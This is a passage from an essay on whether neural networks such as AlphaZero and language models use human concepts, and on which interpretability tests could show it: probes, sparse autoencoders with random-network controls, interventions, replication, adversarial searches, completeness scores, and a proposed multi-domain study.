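Defenders of the inference can reply that games are the harder case. AlphaZero did not have to be understood by people, and it trained on only one kind of board. A language model deals with medicine, jokes, tax law and family quarrels, and if the diversity hypothesis is right, this variety should make its concepts clearer. It also has to work out what people mean. An assistant that misunderstands "urgent" or "keep this between us" will do its job badly even if it knows a lot about other things, so it has a direct reason to learn the distinctions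 people make.

Three of the findings fit this reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Binz and colleagues found that newer text-only models predict people's behavior better than older ones. In Diplomacy, programs worked well with people once training kept them close to human play. These results suggest that more capable systems can also have human-like concepts when people are part of what they have to model.

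The reply is convincing for concepts that people use to communicate. It is weaker for the computations behind an answer, because a system can share a vocabulary with people while much of its computation works differently. For example, a model can talk about carrying the 1 while adding in another way. The reply also gives little reason to expect human concepts in systems that mostly exchange data with other programs.

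### Which differences weaken the inference most?

| Rank | Difference | Human concepts in open-ended systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No exact measure of success | Less likely, unless people supply the target |
| 2 | Human text instead of unlimited self-play | More likely, but weak evidence of convergence |
| 3 | Memory, tools and other people | Likely where people are involved, but less stable |
| 4 | No ready-made theory to probe for | As likely, but harder to confirm |
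| 5 | No separate search | Could be more or less likely |
| 6 | Changing rules and hidden information | Perhaps slightly less likely |

The lack of an exact measure of success matters most because it removes a reason for independent learners to converge. Learning from human text matters less, because the prediction that human concepts will appear still holds, though for a different reason than in AlphaZero. The two differences can also offset each other, as they did in Diplomacy, where human games supplied a target that the rules didn't. A system that learns open-ended tasks mainly from outcomes would lack an exact measure and wouldn't have human examples to make up for it.

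Context ranks above the lack of a theory because it can change what a representation stands for, whereas better definitions and labels could partly make up for a missing theory. But more labels won't produce a single definition of a contested concept, so for those concepts the lack of a theory matters almost as much as context. Search ranks low because the gap it leaves already exists in chess. It is as much a reason to doubt how much of AlphaZero the AlphaZero result covers as to doubt that the result extends to other systems. Changing rules and hidden information come last because there is little evidence that they matter by themselves.

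## What interpretability evidence would support the general claim?

The general claim is that learned systems in many domains, including open-ended ones, use concepts that people have or can learn for most of their computation. To support it, researchers need evidence for all five claims set out at the beginning, from decoding a human concept to explaining most of what a network does. For each claim, a simpler explanation would account for the same result, and a good test includes a control that rules it out.

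| Claim | What to measure | Control | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human concept is decodable | Accuracy of a weak probe on new inputs | The same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network | The trained network scores no higher than the controls |
| The network uses it | Change in the output when the concept's activations change | Random changes of the same size | The output changes no more than for random changes, or in the wrong way |
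| Other networks in the domain have it | How many separately trained networks pass the first two tests | Repeated runs of the method on one network | Repeated runs agree, but most other networks fail |
| Human concepts recur in other domains | Share of a fixed list of concepts that pass in each domain | Made-up concepts of similar complexity | Human concepts pass no more often than made-up ones |
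| Human concepts account for most of what the network does | Performance that survives when only named concepts remain | The same number of random features | Most of the performance disappears, even with better tools and longer lists |

The fourth test shows only whether networks have the human concepts of their own domains. To test whether a single concept, such as a threat, recurs in both chess and English, researchers could use other concepts to fit a translation between a chess network and a language model, then translate the chess network's direction for threats. If adding the result made the language model write about threats, and a translation fitted on shuffled pairs didn't, the two networks would plausibly share the concept. The difficulty is deciding which chess and English concepts to pair when fitting the translation.

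### Choosing concepts and domains in advance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested so many small regions that some matched the photographs by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language network with random weights, where some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

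A team that looks for 100 concepts at 20 layers runs 2,000 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 100 will come out positive by chance. A standard statistical correction can account for this, but it can't account for researchers trying several definitions of a concept and reporting the one that works, or choosing to study proteins because biologists have already labelled so many of them.

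Researchers should preregister tests of the general claim by publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, one of the remedies psychologists adopted when many of their published findings failed to replicate. Experts who haven't seen the network's activations should write the list of concepts, with a definition and a passing score for each. The list should also include some made-up concepts that no expert uses. If the network represents these as clearly as the real ones, it may make a great many properties easy to decode, and finding the human concepts would be weak evidence for the claim.

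The choice of domains matters just as much. The existing successes come mostly from fields where people already had good concepts to look for, such as those in Stockfish's code for chess and in curated databases for biology. Testing domains picked at random from a list of tasks would show whether this has made the results look better than they are.

### What untrained networks reveal about the tools

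Researchers often judge the features from a sparse autoencoder by how well a language model's descriptions of them predict when they activate. In one common test, the model receives a feature's description and new texts with some words highlighted, then predicts whether the highlighted words activate the feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The test did have some sensitivity, since the score fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers replaced each word's usual input numbers with new random ones every time the word appeared.

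The likely reason is that even an untrained network receives real text, in which the same word is always represented by the same numbers. An autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in such a network, and people can easily describe it, although the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were more abstract, while features in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few in every layer.

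Chess provides the best reply. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network that had learned from the written moves of games, and on an untrained copy. They measured how well single features classify properties of the board (coverage), and how well the most precise features together predict the whole board (reconstruction). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of methods for finding features, report the best scores:

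| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Heap and colleagues knew of this result and argue that text is different because its concepts tend to be rare and to line up with particular words. This helps an autoencoder find them even in a random network, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. They also mention earlier research in which description scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and the gap between trained and random networks was larger in their own smallest models too.

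These results are compatible because they come from different tests. A description score measures whether someone can say what activates a feature, which is easy when the feature just detects a word. Karvonen and colleagues compared features with facts about the board that the input didn't state. Simon and Zou made a similar comparison for proteins and found no features for biological concepts in a network with shuffled weights. Features from untrained networks are therefore a serious problem for claims based on descriptions alone, but a much smaller one for claims based on concepts defined independently of the network.

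Even then, the answer may be predictable from the input alone. In the first layer of the chess network, where probes find little information about the board, the autoencoder's features still reached a reconstruction score of 0.52. Many pieces were on their starting squares, and when the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on an untrained network also predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89, because players tend to lose these rights as the game goes on.

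The autoencoder also needs a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 rather than 0.72 for detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 rather than 0.72 for editing the model's answers.

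As Shi and colleagues point out, the rest of each handicapped autoencoder could still learn, so the comparison doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real. The common scores are too easy to pass, but on a harder test, random directions worked much worse than learned ones. In that test, researchers changed only a few features to try to control which of two people GPT-2 named at the end of a sentence.

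### Changing a concept and predicting the result

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an intervention on a language model that had correctly answered "Austin", the capital of Texas. When researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The success of such a specific prediction is strong evidence, because almost any damage to the network could have stopped it from answering "Austin", but very little would have made it answer "Sacramento".

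Barez and colleagues distinguish three things to check. A feature is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. It is specific if changing it affects this behaviour more than others:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ|effects on all behaviours tested|

Suppose removing a feature for pins lowers a chess network's accuracy by 30 percentage points on puzzles with pins and by 10 points on each of two other kinds of puzzle. The feature's specificity is 30 / (30 + 10 + 10), or 0.6. If removing it lowered accuracy by 30 points on all three kinds, its specificity would be 0.33, and the feature would probably be doing something more general than detecting pins.

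A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may produce the same output by another route. Researchers would have to remove these backup routes too before concluding that the network doesn't use a concept. Positive results can also mislead, because a large intervention may activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which even causal methods produced explanations for random networks. Interventions therefore need controls, and correctly predicting the direction of an effect is stronger evidence than finding a large one.

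### Repeating the test on other networks

Squires and Ravikumar showed that several lists of features can fit the same activations, so matching lists is a poor way to test whether two networks share a concept. A better test is to define the concept by the property of the inputs it describes, then check whether each network represents and uses it in some form.

The training runs should differ in random seed, architecture and training data. Different seeds show whether the concept was an accident of one run. Different architectures show whether it depends on the design, since a concept found in only one design is evidence about that design and not about learners in general. Different training data matter most for the general claim, because a concept that appears only in networks trained on human examples probably came from those examples.

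Explanations also need to be retested, preferably by people who didn't propose them. Barez and colleagues recount a disagreement over how small networks carry out certain algebraic operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader account. If experts can disagree about networks this small, one team's explanation of a large system shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

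### Looking for inputs where the concept fails

KataGo's evaluations of whether a group of stones was safe matched human ones until an opponent brought about a ring-shaped group. A test of the general claim should therefore include an adversarial search for inputs on which people apply the concept correctly but the network doesn't. For each failure, researchers should check whether the network's feature for the concept responded wrongly or whether the network misused a correct feature. Only a wrong response from the feature would show that the network's concept differs from the human one.

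A feature can fail to track its concept even when no one is trying to fool it. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter. Someone monitoring the general feature would miss the word, even though the network has the information. A linear probe for the same concept can reveal such gaps because it will respond where the feature does not.

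*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends testing explanations on unusual prompts for a related reason. An explanation can fit a network's average behaviour but miss a pathway that becomes active only in rare cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that researchers have tested interpretable replacements for networks only on samples of inputs, without any worst-case guarantee. A search that finds no failures is more reassuring the harder the opponent tried to find them, so researchers should report that effort along with the result.

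### Can people predict what the system will do?

If people understand a system's concepts, they should be able to predict its behaviour better. Barez and colleagues propose measuring

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

on cases that the participants haven't seen. The comparison without an explanation is essential, because a chess player can predict many of a strong program's moves just by looking for good ones.

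Another group should receive a false but equally plausible explanation, along with the same examples. Suppose players predict 50% of a program's moves without help, 65% after learning its real concepts and 63% after learning false ones. Most of the gain would then come from studying the examples or from trying harder. The experiment with the four grandmasters had no such group. It also left out the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, which a test of the general claim must include.

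Who makes the predictions also matters, because an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher and useless to a doctor, or the reverse. If the aim is to oversee a medical system, doctors should make the predictions.

### Completeness: removing everything without a name

A network could pass all of these tests for a hundred human concepts and still do most of its work with something else. A completeness test checks for this. Researchers keep the parts of the network that their explanation covers, replace all the others with values that carry no information about the current input, and measure how well the network still performs. The replacement values can be averages, for example, or activations from unrelated inputs. The result is

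share preserved = (P(named) − P(none)) / (P(all) − P(none))

where *P(all)* is the performance of the intact network, *P(named)* its performance with only the named concepts, and *P(none)* its performance when everything has been replaced.

Suppose an autoencoder finds 10,000 features in a network, and people can label 7,000 of them, or 70%. The intact network answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Replacing all the features reduces its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Replacing only the unlabelled features reduces it to 66%. The labelled features therefore preserve (66 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 40%, of the network's above-chance accuracy.

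The 70% figure supports the conclusion that people can describe most of the features the autoencoder found, but it counts every feature equally, however much the network relies on it. The 40% figure indicates that the labelled features alone sustain less than half of the network's performance above guessing. Saying that people understand 70% of the network would confuse the share of features people can describe with the share of performance those features sustain.

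The missing 60% has at least two sources. If all 10,000 features together preserve 80% of the performance, the autoencoder accounts for a loss of 20%, because it failed to capture something the network uses. The other 40% disappeared when the researchers removed the unlabelled features. Those features wouldn't necessarily preserve 40% on their own, because some answers may require both labelled and unlabelled features.

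An autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a set of activations without finding most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43%.

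The result also depends on what counts as no information. If the replacement values in the invented example left the network at 60% instead of 50%, the same 66% would mean that only 20% of the performance had survived. Papers also differ in how they use terms. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses "completeness" to mean how much performance is lost when the explained part is removed. If a network has backup routes, an explanation could score badly on that measure even if it were sufficient by itself.

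### Testing the names as well as the features

Keeping the labelled features can still overstate how much the labels explain, because a feature can carry more information than its label describes. For example, a feature labelled "king safety" might also respond slightly to the number of moves left before a pawn promotes. If researchers leave the feature unchanged, the network can still use this extra information, and any benefit from it will be wrongly attributed to king safety.

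A stricter test replaces the feature's value with its value from another input that the label treats as equivalent. For king safety, the other input would be a position where the king is equally safe but much else is different. If the label captures everything that matters about the feature, the network should play as well as before. This is the idea behind causal scrubbing, a method Barez and colleagues describe for testing explanations in general. Applying it to all the named features at once would measure how much of the network's performance depends on the concepts rather than on features that merely resemble them.

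For a superhuman system, average performance may be the wrong thing to preserve, because named concepts might be enough for a chess program to beat club players yet contribute nothing to its advantage over grandmasters. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for the cases in which the system does better than experts. Lin and colleagues measured how accurately their replacement layers reproduce Leela's activations, but testing the general claim requires measuring how strongly Leela would play with named concepts alone.

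An explanation can score highly and still describe the wrong computation, since two programs can give the same answers in different ways. Researchers can check this by making the same change to a concept in the simplified version and in the original network. If the outputs then differ, the simplified version computes its answers differently from the network.

A low score alone is not strong evidence against the general claim, because the remainder could consist of machine-specific concepts, human concepts that nobody has labelled yet, or information that the autoencoder has scrambled. The evidence would be strong if the remainder stayed large after experts had extended the list and researchers had tried several tools.

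### A study that could decide the question

No single experiment could cover all learned systems, but one study could test the general claim much more directly than any so far:

1. **Choose the systems.** Researchers draw perhaps six domains at random from a list of tasks in which machines outperform people and performance can be measured. The list might include chip layout, warehouse scheduling and the control of a cooling plant, as well as a newly invented board game. Half of the systems learn without human examples.
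2. **Fix the concepts.** Experts in each domain write down their concepts before anyone examines the network. For the new game, a group of people plays for several months, without seeing the program play, and records the ideas they develop.
3. **Train several versions.** Each system has copies with different seeds and at least two architectures. Where human examples exist, one version learns from them and another does not.
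4. **Run the tests.** One team looks for the concepts and intervenes on them, with the controls described above. Another team, rewarded for every failure it finds, searches for inputs on which the network's concepts and the human ones come apart.
5. **Measure the remainder.** The researchers report what share of performance survives with the experts' concepts alone, and then try to teach people what is left. They publish the final unexplained share for every system, including those where the method failed.

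The new board game would be especially informative because nobody would have adapted it to human ideas, as people could have done with chess. If the players and the program arrived at the same concepts separately, that would be direct evidence of convergence.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Experts' concepts preserve most of the performance in all systems, including the superhuman part | Strong support for the general claim |
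| They do so only in systems that learned from human examples | The systems inherited the concepts, and one shouldn't expect them in systems trained without such examples |
| They do so only in games | AlphaZero's concepts reflect something about games |
| Every network uses them, but they preserve little of the performance | Explanations in human terms are true but leave out most of the work |
| They preserve little, but people can learn most of the remainder | The systems are understandable, though only after people learn new concepts |
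| A large remainder recurs in every copy, and nobody can learn it | The best evidence yet for concepts beyond human reach, although better teaching might still succeed |
| A large remainder differs from copy to copy | Either the tools are unreliable or the networks found different solutions, which repeated runs on one network could help distinguish |

The first outcome would be strong evidence for the general claim, because the claim could have failed at many points in the study. But six domains are too few to tell us much about rare kinds of system. Failure in two or three domains would be enough to show that the claim isn't general.

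### What current methods can and cannot do

Researchers could already choose their concepts before testing, with almost no extra work. If they have access to the activations, probing takes little compute even for large networks, as do comparisons with raw inputs and untrained networks. Interventions on single concepts also work in large networks. But they provide limited evidence, because a direction fitted on one set of inputs often works less well on others, and researchers get no warning when it stops working.

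Current methods fall furthest short on completeness. Barez and colleagues report that explanations of particular behaviours typically account for 60–80% of the variation in them. The results are worse for whole networks. In one experiment, researchers replaced the main processing blocks of an 18-layer language model with interpretable features. The simplified model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. It also kept the original attention layers, which move information between words, so part of the computation remained unexplained. It used all the features, including any that nobody could name.

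Researchers can make such a replacement match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by adding a correction for everything the features miss. This is useful for studying the prompt. Using the match to test whether the features are complete would be circular, because the correction supplies whatever they leave out.

Cost grows quickly with size. For the type of replacement used in that experiment, the number of weights is

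N = e · d² · (L² + 3L) / 2

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of activations per layer, and *e* the number of features per activation. Going from 40 layers to 80 and doubling the width makes the replacement about 15 times as large. Training one for a language model with nine billion weights took about 3,844 hours of processing on H100 chips, and Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for frontier models, the most capable ones.

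Many of these models also have a design that makes interventions harder to interpret. They contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each input. Changing a concept in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. The output may then change because of the concept, or because different experts are processing the input.

Replication is also hard at this scale, since no company is likely to train a frontier model ten times to see whether its concepts recur, and outsiders usually can't inspect the activations. Tests with people are slow and expensive for any system. Automated researchers could do some of the work, but Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools for reading activations gave such agents no clear advantage over observing a model's behaviour.

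The proposed study is therefore feasible only for fairly small networks. Leela and KataGo are good places to start, because both are very strong and their weights are public. Researchers could train new copies of similar but smaller programs, and use game results to measure exactly how much performance remains. The answer matters most for frontier language models, but researchers can currently test only whether these models contain and use particular human concepts, not how much of the models' performance depends on them.
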